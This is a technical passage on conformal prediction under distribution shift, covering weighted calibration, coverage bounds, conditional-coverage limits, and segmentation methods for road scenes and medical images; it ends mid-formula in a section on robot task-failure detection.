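Suppose a road system's calibration set has 90 frames taken by day and 10 taken at night. Its threshold gives 95% coverage on day frames and 45% on night frames, or 90% overall. If the car then drives at night half the time, coverage falls to 70%. The calibration set contains the information needed to correct this, but its proportion of night frames is too low.

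Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportions with weights. The weight of an image $x$ is the ratio of its density in the new data to its density in the calibration data:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

In the example, each day frame has a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and each night frame a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. For a new image $x$, calibration image $X_i$ then counts for a share

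$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

of the total. The new image has the remaining share, and because its true score is unknown, the method treats that score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest value for which the calibration scores at or below it have a combined share of at least $1-\alpha$. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

The weighted method has the same coverage guarantee of $1-\alpha$ under three conditions:

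- The relation between image and label has not changed. If two hospitals outline the duodenum by different conventions, this condition fails even for identical scans.
- The developer knows the ratio $w$, at least up to a constant factor.
- Every kind of image that occurs in the new data can also occur in the calibration data.

In practice developers have to estimate the ratio, which requires unlabelled images from the new setting. One way is to train a classifier to tell calibration images from new ones. If it gives an image a probability $\hat p$ of being new, the estimated weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$.

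Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases but only 82.2% after they shifted two of the variables. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. This is good evidence that the method works when there are five variables and enough unlabelled data.

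### Why the weights fail in high dimensions

Weighting has a cost even when the weights are exactly right, because the threshold depends mostly on the few images with large weights. A common formula for the effective number of calibration images is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}\,.$$

The effective sample size for the 90 day frames and 10 night frames is 36, so the weighted threshold varies about as much as one from 36 unweighted frames. In their experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues confirmed that the smaller effective sample fully explained the extra variation in coverage.

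Small differences in many dimensions can reduce the effective sample to almost nothing. Suppose that calibration images have $d$ independent values, each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that every mean in the new images is 0.1. The weight is then

$$w(x) = \exp\Big(0.1\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j - 0.005\,d\Big).$$

Over the calibration images, $w$ has a mean of 1 and $w^2$ has a mean of $\exp(0.01d)$, so the effective share of the calibration set is about $\exp(-0.01d)$.

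| Dimensions | Effective share | Effective number out of 10,000 | AUROC of the best classifier for old and new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9,048 | 59% |
| 100 | 37% | 3,679 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 | 99% |

An effective number below one, which cannot occur in a real sample, means that a handful of images would have nearly all the weight in any set of 10,000 the developer collected. The last column shows that the shift becomes easier to detect as the weights become less useful. Dimension does not affect the ordinary conformal guarantee, but it matters here through the density ratio.

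Estimating the ratio adds further problems. Tibshirani and colleagues say it would be difficult with high-dimensional inputs. Even with five variables, one of their classifiers sometimes gave a 100% probability that an input came from the new data, which made the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 1% and 99%. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) instead caps the ratio while learning it. The cap makes the threshold more stable but gives too little weight to images whose true ratio is above it.

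If very large weights are common enough, adding calibration data also reduces the error more slowly than usual. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the error then shrinks roughly as $m^{-(1-1/p)}$ for $m$ calibration examples, where $p$ lies between 1 and 2 and is smaller when extreme weights are more common. With $p=1.5$, halving the error takes eight times as many examples, instead of the usual four.

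However, a large ratio in one region is not always a problem. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. A bound based on the largest ratio treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is. But these ratios would arise if one kind of image rose from 0.05% of the data to 1.05%, and the effective sample size would still be 83% of the calibration set.

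Weighting also weakens conformal tests for unfamiliar images, because a new image's p-value cannot be lower than its own share of the total weight. If 99 calibration images each have a weight of 1 and the new image has a weight of 20, its p-value is at least $20/119$, or about 0.17, so a test at the 5% level can never flag it. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) addresses this by fitting a smooth distribution to the weighted scores instead of counting them.

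Sometimes only a simple property of the data has changed, such as the mix of scanner models in a hospital. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if images from each scanner model look the same as before, an image's weight is its scanner model's new share of the data divided by the old share, regardless of how many pixels the image has.

*COMPASS* (2025), which builds conformal intervals for measurements from medical segmentations, estimates its weights from summaries of the network's internal features. With 20 features that each differ by 0.1, the effective share would be 82%. But the summaries must capture whatever affects the errors. If they omit the blur from a new scanner, the weights cannot correct for it. The proof also assumes the true density ratio, which a hospital can only estimate.

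### Objects missing from the calibration images

Suppose the calibration frames contain no crates but the new data do. A frame with a crate has zero density under the calibration distribution, so its weight is infinite. That frame then receives all of the total weight, which makes the threshold infinite, and the prediction set contains every known class. Even this set is wrong at the crate's pixels, because "crate" is not a known class.

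No other choice of weights would help, because weights change how much each calibration score counts, and none of those scores shows how the network behaves on a crate. If 5% of new frames contain crates, and the system is wrong on all of them and on 10% of the rest, its error rate is 14.5% instead of 10%.

With an accurate ratio, the user would at least see a warning in the prediction set itself. Given 99 calibration frames of weight 1 and an error rate of 10%, the set contains every label once the new frame's weight exceeds 11. But a classifier only gives a frame with a crate such a large weight if it detects that the frame is unusual, so the method again depends on detecting the crate. If the estimator misses the crate, the prediction set looks ordinary but has no valid guarantee.

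Developers can estimate how often such gaps will occur. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good–Turing method, which estimates the share of future cases that will be of unseen kinds. The estimate equals the share of collected cases whose kind appears exactly once. If 20 of 1,000 recorded road objects are the only ones of their kind, about 2% of future objects should be of kinds not yet recorded. The estimate shows whether a developer needs more data, but assumes that future objects come from the same roads as the recorded ones.

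### A bound on the coverage lost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, ask how much coverage ordinary or weighted conformal prediction can lose when nobody knows the density ratio. The developer gives each calibration example a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for examples that are probably more like the new one. Then

$$\Pr(\text{covered}) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R,R^{i}\big).$$

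Here $R$ is the list of calibration scores followed by the new score, and $R^i$ is the same list with the new score and the $i$-th calibration score swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For exchangeable data, all the distances are 0, so the full guarantee holds.

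Measuring the change in scores instead of images greatly reduces the effect of dimension on the coverage bound. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 dimensions, the total variation distance between old and new images is 0.89, and a bound based on the images allows coverage to fall by 99 percentage points. If the score depends on only one of the 1,000 values, the distance between old and new scores is 0.04, and the bound allows a fall of about 8 points. A network whose scores barely respond to an irrelevant change in its images can therefore keep most of its coverage guarantee. This is the best reply to the claim that conformal prediction must fail whenever high-dimensional data change.

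But the bound does not tell a developer how much coverage has actually been lost. Computing it requires the distribution of the new scores, which depend on labels the developer doesn't have. Barber and colleagues recommend choosing weights from general knowledge, such as the expectation that recent examples are more relevant. If each example's weight is $\rho$ times that of the next, two cases have simple limits:

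- Under gradual drift, where the distribution moves by at most $\epsilon$ per example, the loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, this is 2 percentage points.
- After a sudden change $k$ examples ago, the loss is at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho=0.99$, this is 5 points after 300 examples, but immediately after the change the bound guarantees nothing.

On 3,444 readings from the Australian electricity market, with a coverage target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered the true value 85.2% of the time and the weighted version 89.0%. Shuffling the readings made them exchangeable and raised ordinary conformal prediction's coverage to 89.9%, so the drift in the data caused the loss of coverage.

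Tibshirani and colleagues' weights can correct a large shift in the data if the developer knows its density ratio, while fixed weights can limit the loss of coverage from a small, unknown shift. Barber and colleagues state that if new data bear no resemblance to the old, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Guarding against a limited set of shifts

A developer can also choose a set of possible shifts in advance and calibrate for the worst of them. Barber and colleagues cite work by Maxime Cauchois and others that does this for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. If the distribution of scores moves by at most 0.05 in total variation distance, the error rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points, so calibrating for a 5% error rate guarantees at most 10% after the shift.

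This protection can make the marked area much larger. In Mossina and Friedrich's polyp experiment, halving the error rate more than tripled the margin around the masks. To keep the error at 10% under a shift of 0.10 or more, the developer would have to calibrate for an error rate of zero, which requires marking the whole image.

Protecting against changes in the mix of known conditions is often more practical. The developer of a road-scene model could calibrate separately for day, night, rain and snow and use the strictest threshold everywhere. The guarantee then holds for any mixture of the four, as long as the distribution of frames within each condition stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested a worst-case method of this kind on mixtures of 26 domains. It met the coverage target in every test environment, while standard conformal prediction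 missed it in some. But its coverage was far above the target, which suggests that its prediction sets were larger than necessary. Methods that adapted to the mixture met the target without this excess.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to any chosen family of density ratios, including shifts that change the labels as well as the images. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) accepts a small loss of coverage in return for smaller prediction sets. On six datasets, its method reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to as little as 3.2% and produced sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method.

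Zou and Liu (2024) confirm in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* that ordinary split conformal prediction loses coverage on domains absent from the training data. They prove that their alternative is valid, but they tested it only on simulated data.

### Recalibrating in the new setting

Recalibrating on labelled examples from the new setting restores the ordinary guarantee without requiring a model of the shift. On Camelyon17, recalibrating on 1,000 shifted images brought coverage back to its target. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) reports a similar result on one of its datasets, where calibrating on familiar kinds of molecule gave too little coverage for new kinds, and calibrating on new kinds corrected it.

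Adhikary and colleagues measured how many local scans a hospital would need. With 25 labelled RAOS cases, the best of their high-probability methods restored the 10% limit for the liver, spleen, stomach, bladder and both kidneys, and at least 61% of the marked voxels were correct. For the other six organs, the masks met the limit by covering almost everything, and fewer than 0.2% of the marked voxels were correct. The pancreas needed about 40 cases and the oesophagus about 80 before half the marked voxels were correct. The duodenum, gallbladder and adrenal glands did not reach half with 100 cases. All the local cases came from one site, so other hospitals might need more.

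*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) presents a method intended to avoid relabelling. The method learns a map that converts old labelled inputs into the style of the new domain, then corrects for the remaining mismatch. Such a map might make a dry road look snowy, but there is no reason to expect it to add crates that were never in the old images.

**Updating after every prediction.** An online method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021) changes the error rate used for calibration as results arrive. If the target is $\alpha$ and the current setting is $\alpha_t$, the update is

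$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last prediction set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the speed. After a miss, the next sets become larger. With $\alpha=10\%$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers the setting from 10% to 9.55%, and a success raises it to 10.05%.

The long-run error rate approaches the target however the data change. With these settings and a starting value of 10%, the error rate is within 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 predictions, or about ten minutes of video at 17 frames a second. But the guarantee covers only the average over time, so the system could fail on every frame of a short snowstorm and compensate with overly large prediction sets later.

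The method also requires feedback after each prediction on whether it was correct. A radiologist who corrects every outline provides this feedback, but a moving car has no such source. The proof also assumes that a prediction set containing every option is always correct. This holds for a mask that covers the whole image, but not for a crate's pixels when the set lists all 19 classes, none of which is "crate".

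### Placing a detector before the predictor

A detector that rejects unfamiliar images before they reach the predictor restores the guarantee only for familiar images, and only if the calibration accounts for the detector rejecting some familiar images too. For example, if the detector accepts 80% of familiar images and the predictor would fail on 10% of all familiar images, every failure could be among the accepted ones, which would raise the error rate to 12.5%.

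To avoid this, a developer can finalize the detector first, run it on the calibration images, and calibrate the predictor only on the ones the detector accepts. These images are then exchangeable with new familiar images that the detector accepts, so the usual proof applies. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes an earlier method that also selects inputs first and then calibrates on the accepted ones.

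The remaining risk comes from frames with unknown objects that the detector fails to reject. Suppose 5% of frames contain an unknown object, the detector wrongly rejects 5% of familiar frames, and the predictor fails on 10% of the familiar frames that pass. In the worst case, the predictor also fails on every accepted frame with an unknown object.

| Unknown objects the detector misses | Worst-case error rate on accepted frames |
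|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| 5% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 12.4% |
| All | 14.7% |

Without a detector, the error rate would be 14.5%. A good detector therefore brings it close to the original rate, but guaranteeing that rate requires a bound on how many unknown objects the detector misses. A conformal outlier test, like the one Angelopoulos and Bates describe, doesn't provide that bound. Calibrating on collected obstacles would again require assuming that future obstacles resemble them.

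Fog and new scanners are easier cases, because developers can collect examples in advance and measure how often the detector misses them. Developers might also be able to detect these changes from many images together, since conformal tests can monitor a stream of data for signs that it is no longer exchangeable. Such a test could detect a seasonal change such as the start of winter, but a crate in a single frame would hardly affect the result.

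Abstaining can improve coverage in practice even without a proof. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested three models that match images to text, rejecting any input whose prediction set had more than five labels. Coverage on the remaining inputs was 88% to 90%, against a target of 90%. But only 47% to 74% of the inputs remained, and the paper notes that these figures are not conformal guarantees.

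A prediction set can also be large because the input is difficult, even if it is familiar. In the molecule experiments, abstention mostly removed cases where similar molecules had conflicting labels, and depended less on whether a molecule was new. A road system that abstained in this way might reject many blurred cyclists but still accept a clearly visible crate confidently labelled "road".

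## Whether the guarantee covers the errors that matter

Even when new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, a conformal guarantee bounds only the error the developer chose to measure, averaged over the cases the developer chose to include. A driver mainly fears that the detector will miss an object, and a surgeon fears that it will miss part of a tumour in one particular patient. Supporters of calibration reply that developers can choose the error and the cases to suit the use. This works for some errors, but for others the calibration set lacks the necessary examples or the prediction sets become too large to use.

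### False alarms and missed objects

The conformal p-values of Bates and colleagues limit false alarms on familiar images but don't limit misses on images with unknown objects. Suppose 100 of 10,000 frames contain a crate, which the network has never seen, and three tests each flag 5% of the familiar frames. Each test raises 495 false alarms, but the three could miss different numbers of the frames with crates.

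| Test | Familiar frames flagged | Frames with a crate flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image and flags 5% at random | 495 | 5 |
| Scores most crates above familiar frames | 495 | 95 |
| Scores crates below familiar frames | 495 | 0 |

All three tests meet the same 5% bound. A developer can tell them apart only by trying them on frames with crates.

To bound the probability of missed detections, the developer must calibrate on unknown objects instead of familiar images. For each of $m$ collected objects, the developer records the highest OOD score inside it. If the threshold is the $j$-th smallest of these scores, the detector misses a new object, exchangeable with the collected ones, with probability at most $j/(m+1)$. With 99 objects, the fifth smallest score gives a bound of 5%. With fewer than 19 objects, a 5% bound is impossible unless the detector flags everything.

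For the bound to hold for new kinds of object, each kind can contribute only one score, however many frames show it. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 31 kinds, so the lowest possible bound on the miss rate is 1/32, or 3.1%, with the threshold at the lowest of the 31 scores. LostAndFound has seven kinds, so its lowest possible bound is 1/8, or 12.5%. Both figures assume that the next kind of obstacle is exchangeable with the collected ones.

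A bound on misses can also conflict with a bound on false alarms, because lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. RbA had to flag 22.57% of the road in LostAndFound to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, so no threshold on those images keeps its missed pixels to 5% and its false alarms to 1%. Calibration can show that the two bounds conflict, but meeting both requires a better detector.

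Hospitals are in a better position, because they usually fear missing part of a known structure, such as a polyp, and they have labelled examples for conformal risk control.

### Average coverage and individual cases

Suppose 2% of images contain an unusual object, and the prediction set is wrong for all of them. If it is right for 91.8% of the other images, overall coverage is still 90%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, ask whether a guarantee can rule this out. Marginal coverage only averages over inputs, while conditional coverage requires

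$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for almost every input $x$, where $C(X)$ is the prediction set and $Y$ is the true answer.

Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution, its prediction intervals have infinite average length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly.

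The proof starts with any input $x$ and any possible answer $y$. The calibration set almost certainly doesn't contain $x$, so it looks the same whether or not $y$ is the right answer for $x$. The method must therefore include $y$ in its set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Since this holds for every $y$, an interval for a numerical answer has infinite average length. With 19 classes and an error rate of 10%, the same argument gives sets of at least 17.1 classes on average.

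A method can achieve this without looking at the data, by returning every possible answer with probability $1-\alpha$ and nothing otherwise. Barber and colleagues call this solution meaningless. It resembles the outlier test that flags 5% of images at random. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median answer at a given input.

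Digital images do not strictly meet the theorem's condition, because only finitely many are possible. But the same street frame is so unlikely to recur exactly that this makes no practical difference.

**Groups above a minimum size.** Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A simple way to meet it is to lower the overall error rate to $\alpha\delta$, because even if all the errors fall in one group of size $\delta$, the error rate there is at most $\alpha\delta/\delta = \alpha$. To keep the error rate at or below 10% in every group that makes up at least 2% of the population, this method requires an overall error rate of 0.2%. That takes at least 499 calibration images, and the prediction sets must cover nearly all of the hardest cases.

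Their main theorem shows that no method can do much better. Let $L_P(1-\alpha)$ be the shortest average length that achieves coverage $1-\alpha$ when the distribution $P$ is known. If no single input has positive probability, any method with the group guarantee has an average length of at least

$$\inf_{c\in[0,1]} \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\, L_P(1-c\alpha\delta).$$

At $c=1$, this is the length the simple method needs. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to methods that sometimes return an empty set at random and use longer intervals otherwise.

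If the errors of a numerical prediction follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary 90% interval is 3.29 long. The simple method needs a length of 6.18 for groups that make up 2% of cases, and the theorem's lower limit is about 6.17. The group guarantee therefore almost doubles the length of every interval, including those for ordinary cases.

Unknown classes also limit coverage. If 2% of frames contain an unknown object such as a crate, overall coverage cannot exceed 98%, which is below the 99.8% that the simple method needs.

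Developers can avoid the theorem by naming in advance the groups they care about. If the groups do not overlap, calibrating separately for each one gives every group its own guarantee, but each group then needs enough calibration data of its own. In a calibration set of 1,000 frames, a group that makes up 2% of the frames has only 20 examples, just enough to set a threshold at an error rate of 5%.

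For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each sufficiently large group and give each new input the highest threshold among the groups that contain it. Whether the prediction sets stay small depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which measures how many ways the groups can divide the inputs.

One natural collection is the set of all balls, each containing the images within some distance of a central image. A guarantee for every large enough ball would apply to the images most similar to any given one. In $d$ dimensions, this collection has a VC dimension of $d+1$. Barber and colleagues prove that if $d \ge 2n+1$ for $n$ data points, any method that works for all exchangeable data is subject to the same lower limit as before. Cityscapes frames have 6.3 million values, so this condition holds for any $n$ up to about 3.1 million. Coverage for similar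 images therefore depends on the dimension of the image, unlike average coverage.

The positive result requires a VC dimension well below $\delta n/\log^2 n$, up to an unspecified constant. For groups that make up at least 10% of the data ($\delta = 0.1$), $\delta n/\log^2 n$ is about 12 with 10,000 calibration images and about 520 with a million. By comparison, balls defined by 20 features have a VC dimension of 21. Developers therefore need a large calibration set and a short list of features that captures the relevant differences.

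*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, describes a method that guarantees coverage under every change in a chosen family of input changes, if that family has finitely many dimensions, such as reweightings of day, night and rain. For richer families, the method instead estimates the coverage it achieves. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* reports using a general-purpose family for corrupted photographs and wildlife camera images because a suitable one was hard to define.

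The bounds are looser still for groups that depend on both the image and its label. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, the 2025 paper on families of density ratios, bounds the coverage error in such groups by a sum of three terms. For a group that makes up 2% of the data, with an error rate of 10% and a confidence of 95%, one term alone is 133 percentage points with 10,000 calibration examples and 13 points with a million. The real error may be much smaller, but the bound doesn't help a developer with 10,000 examples, because coverage error can't exceed 100 points anyway.

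### Misses concentrated in a few patients

Conformal risk control limits the average share of missed pixels, but the misses can still be concentrated in a few images. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, measured this for polyp segmentation with the network PraNet. They split 798 images into 70% for calibration and 30% for testing, and repeated the split 100 times.

With a limit of 10% on missed pixels, the masks from ordinary risk control covered 90.0% of each polyp's pixels on average. But the share covered in an individual image differed from 90% by 15.7 percentage points on average. Because no image can exceed 90% by more than 10 points, these figures imply that at most about 21% of images fell below 90%, and that the masks for those images covered, on average, at most about 54% of the polyp.

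Luo and Zhou attribute part of the problem to using one probability cut-off for all images. Their method, conformal risk adaptation (CRA), marks the smallest set of pixels that contains a required share of the image's total predicted probability, and calibration sets that share. Suppose an image has four pixels, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05. A cut-off of 0.5 marks none, while a required share of 90% marks the first three.

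Because the method uses the total probability, it needs accurate probabilities. A second version, CCRA, first corrects them using separate images. A third version, CCRA-S, also divides the images into groups by total predicted probability, which roughly reflects the size of the polyp, and calibrates each group separately.

| Method | Average share of polyp found | Standard deviation | Average distance from 90% |
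|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk control | 90.0% | 25.1% | 15.7% |
| CRA | 90.1% | 21.1% | 14.3% |
| CCRA | 90.1% | 16.1% | 11.3% |
| CCRA-S | 90.8% | 15.8% | 10.1% |

Correcting the probabilities helped more than the adaptive rule alone, and the full method reduced the average distance by about a third. Luo and Zhou note that this distance cannot fall to zero, because results for individual images would vary even with perfect probabilities.

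CCRA-S also guarantees an average for each group, not a limit for each patient. If PraNet assigns almost no probability to a flat, pale polyp, those pixels rank last, and the mask would have to cover most of the image to include them. The low predicted probability would also put the image in a group with small polyps, even if the polyp were large.

### Pixels and whole objects

A guarantee that 95% of the pixels in a Cityscapes frame receive the right label still allows about 105,000 wrong pixels, enough to mislabel every pixel of 41 crates that each measure 50 by 50 pixels.

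A network also tends to get all of a crate's pixels wrong together, so they are not independent trials. If each pair of $m$ pixels has a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the average error over those pixels varies as much as an average over

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pixels. For 2,500 pixels and a correlation of 0.5, this number is 2. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, it is 10.

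**Calibrating groups of pixels.** Brunekreef, Marcus and colleagues (2023), in an unrelated paper also called *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, treat a segmentation network as a separate classifier for each pixel position. Pooling the scores from all positions to set one threshold gives the right coverage on average over the image, but coverage may be poor at the edges. Setting a separate threshold for each position avoids this problem, but each image then provides only one score per threshold.

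Their compromise, Kandinsky calibration, has three steps:

1. Collect the calibration scores separately at each position.
2. Group positions with similar score distributions, possibly restricting the groups to simple shapes such as rings.
3. Pool the scores within each group to get one threshold for the group.

The name comes from the concentric rings produced by grouping positions in photographs of people, who are usually near the centre. The tests covered three ways of grouping: k-means clustering, rings found by a genetic algorithm, and rings with smooth curved boundaries. The table gives the coverage error, which combines the differences between intended and actual coverage at 20 levels. Lower values are better.

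| Calibration | 20,000 photographs | 100 photographs | 77 pancreas patients | 27 pancreas patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each position separately | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.217 | 0.249 |
| All positions together | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.177 | 0.175 |
| K-means groups | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.145 | 0.168 |
| Rings, genetic algorithm | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.150 | 0.152 |
| Rings, curved boundaries | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.152 | 0.165 |

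Grouping worked best in three of the four experiments, the exception being the one with 20,000 photographs, where separate thresholds did better. With 100 photographs, curved rings had less than half the error of separate thresholds. The pancreas results were fairly poor with every method.

Brunekreef and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the shape of the groups for each task. Rings suit centred photographs, while a road camera would probably need horizontal bands that reflect distance. In either case, the method corrects for an object's position but not its type, so a crate and the asphalt beside it would usually share a threshold.

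A method that gives each pixel its own set of labels doesn't capture how the pixels in a region change label together. Its prediction for the image includes every combination of those labels. If 100 pixels could each be "sheep" or "cow", there are about $10^{30}$ possible masks, and nearly all of them show an animal that is a speckled mix of the two.

CONSIGN, the method by Viti and colleagues, excludes most of these combinations. It starts with sample predictions from a network with dropout, an ensemble or a similar model. Principal component analysis then finds a few patterns $u_1,\dots,u_K$ in which the scores of many pixels rise and fall together. With $\mu$ as the average of the samples, a candidate mask takes the highest-scoring label at each pixel of

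$$\mu + \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k u_k .$$

Changing one coefficient $c_k$ might switch an entire region's label from sheep to cow. Calibration determines how wide the coefficients' ranges must be for the set to contain a sufficiently accurate mask with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

Viti and colleagues tested CONSIGN with two or five patterns on heart scans, lung scans, and photographs of animals and vehicles. They estimated the number of different masks in each prediction set by sampling. CONSIGN's sets were consistently smaller than those of both a pixel-by-pixel method and one that averages scores over neighbouring pixels. The difference was several orders of magnitude on lung scans but much smaller on photographs, where even CONSIGN's sets were large. In the vehicle experiment, ten sampled masks were enough to reach the required coverage.

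A mask can count as "sufficiently accurate" and still miss an object. Viti and colleagues compute the accuracy for each label and average over labels, so that large regions do not dominate. In the photograph experiments, they used eight labels and required an average of 70% to 80%. In an image with all eight, a mask that misses one label completely and is otherwise perfect scores 87.5%. The lung scans had only two labels, background and cancer, so a mask that misses the cancer completely scores at most 50%, below all the limits they used.

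CONSIGN also depends on disagreement among the sample predictions. If every sample labels a crate "road", the patterns may all leave those pixels unchanged, however widely the coefficients range. When this happens in too many calibration images, the calibration stops without a result, so the user at least knows there is a problem. If it happens in only 2% of them, prediction sets with 90% coverage can still miss the true segmentation in all of those images.

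**Several masks for one object.** *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* generates a set of candidate masks for an object after the user selects a pixel inside it. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the set is meant to contain at least one mask whose intersection over union (IoU) with the true mask is above a chosen level.

The masks come from running one network with different settings, such as a higher or lower probability cut-off. For each calibration query, the method records which settings give a good mask. It looks for the smallest group of settings such that, for a share $1-\alpha$ of the queries, at least one setting in the group gives a good mask. Finally, it removes near-duplicate masks and recalculates the IoU level.

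| Task | Calibration queries | Final IoU level | Target coverage | Single best setting | Set of masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm fields | 2,476 | 0.70 | 80% | 66.3% | 79.7% |
| Cells | 925 | 0.76 | 80% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Vehicles in Cityscapes | 105 | 0.84 | 90% | 66.1% | 84.3% |

Using several masks helped most with fields and vehicles, where the main question is often whether two regions belong to one object. It helped little with cells, where most errors are along the outline.

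Coverage for vehicles was 5.7 percentage points below the target. Chance could explain this, since there were only 105 calibration queries and 121 test queries. But the main version of the method guarantees coverage only as the calibration set becomes very large. The researchers also chose the error rate and initial IoU level after looking at the calibration results, although they expect this had little effect.

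The guarantee applies only once someone has selected a query pixel inside an object, so it doesn't cover an obstacle that nobody has noticed. If query pixels are chosen at random, a vehicle of 40,000 pixels is 100 times as likely to be queried as one of 400, so high overall coverage could hide poor results for distant vehicles.

### When a valid set is too large

A prediction set is small enough to use when the same action is acceptable for every class in it. "Grass or vegetation" may be enough for a car that only needs to stay on the road, while "road or pedestrian" is not, although both sets contain two classes.

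Acting only on small prediction sets weakens the guarantee in the same way as rejecting images with a detector, unless the developer calibrates on the accepted frames alone. For example, suppose a system reports that the road is clear, blocked or possibly either, and is right 90% of the time when "possibly either" counts as right. If it gives a definite answer on only 20% of frames and the car acts only on those, half of the answers the car acts on are wrong.

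Several candidate masks can be useful to a person with time to choose between them. In the instance experiments, most sets contained three masks or fewer, and the largest, for farm fields, contained five. A self-driving car can't rely on a person to choose, but it can avoid the whole area the masks cover. If one mask has an IoU above 0.84 with a vehicle, the combined area includes more than 84% of that vehicle. The guarantee therefore extends to the combined area, though the car may also have to avoid a large stretch of empty road.

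Sometimes no useful set exists. For farm fields, 90% coverage at an IoU above 0.8 was impossible, because for more than 10% of the calibration queries none of the network's settings produced a mask that good. The guarantee therefore had to allow a higher error rate and a lower IoU. A better segmentation network could raise this limit, but more calibration images would only have made the estimate of it more precise.

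## Whether the guarantee should cover the whole system instead of the image

A self-driving car can mislabel thousands of pixels of distant trees without harm, but crash because it missed one chain across the road. Some roboticists therefore want to bound the chance of a collision or a failed task instead of the segmentation error. Each trip then contributes one number, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, however many pixels the camera has.

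Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue for considering the whole system, using the example of a delivery drone. If the drone fails to detect an unfamiliar kind of bird far away, probably nothing happens, but failing to detect a nearby tree can cause a crash. They want monitors that use all of the robot's sensors and estimate whether an error will affect its decisions. This is a position paper without experiments, and they concede that provable safety guarantees are "virtually unattainable" without restrictive assumptions, because nobody can list everything in the environment that might affect a network.

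Errors within a trip are correlated. Training mixes images from many trips, but a single trip usually has one kind of weather. An error rate of 5% per frame could mean one bad frame in 20 on every trip, which a planner can often tolerate, or complete failure on one trip in 20.

### Detecting a shift from failed tasks

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) develops a statistical test based on this idea. Each attempt at a task has a cost between 0 (success) and 1 (failure), and new environments count as OOD only if the robot's expected cost is higher there than in its training environments. A wind that blows the robot towards obstacles is therefore OOD, but a change in lighting that doesn't affect the robot is not.

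The method first bounds the cost in familiar environments. A robot's policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions. The researchers choose a distribution $P_0$ over policies before seeing the data, train on $m$ environments to get a new distribution $P$, and draw one policy $\pi$ from it. PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how well a learned model performs on new data from the same source, then gives an upper limit on the policy's expected cost:

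$$\bar C = C_S(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}$$

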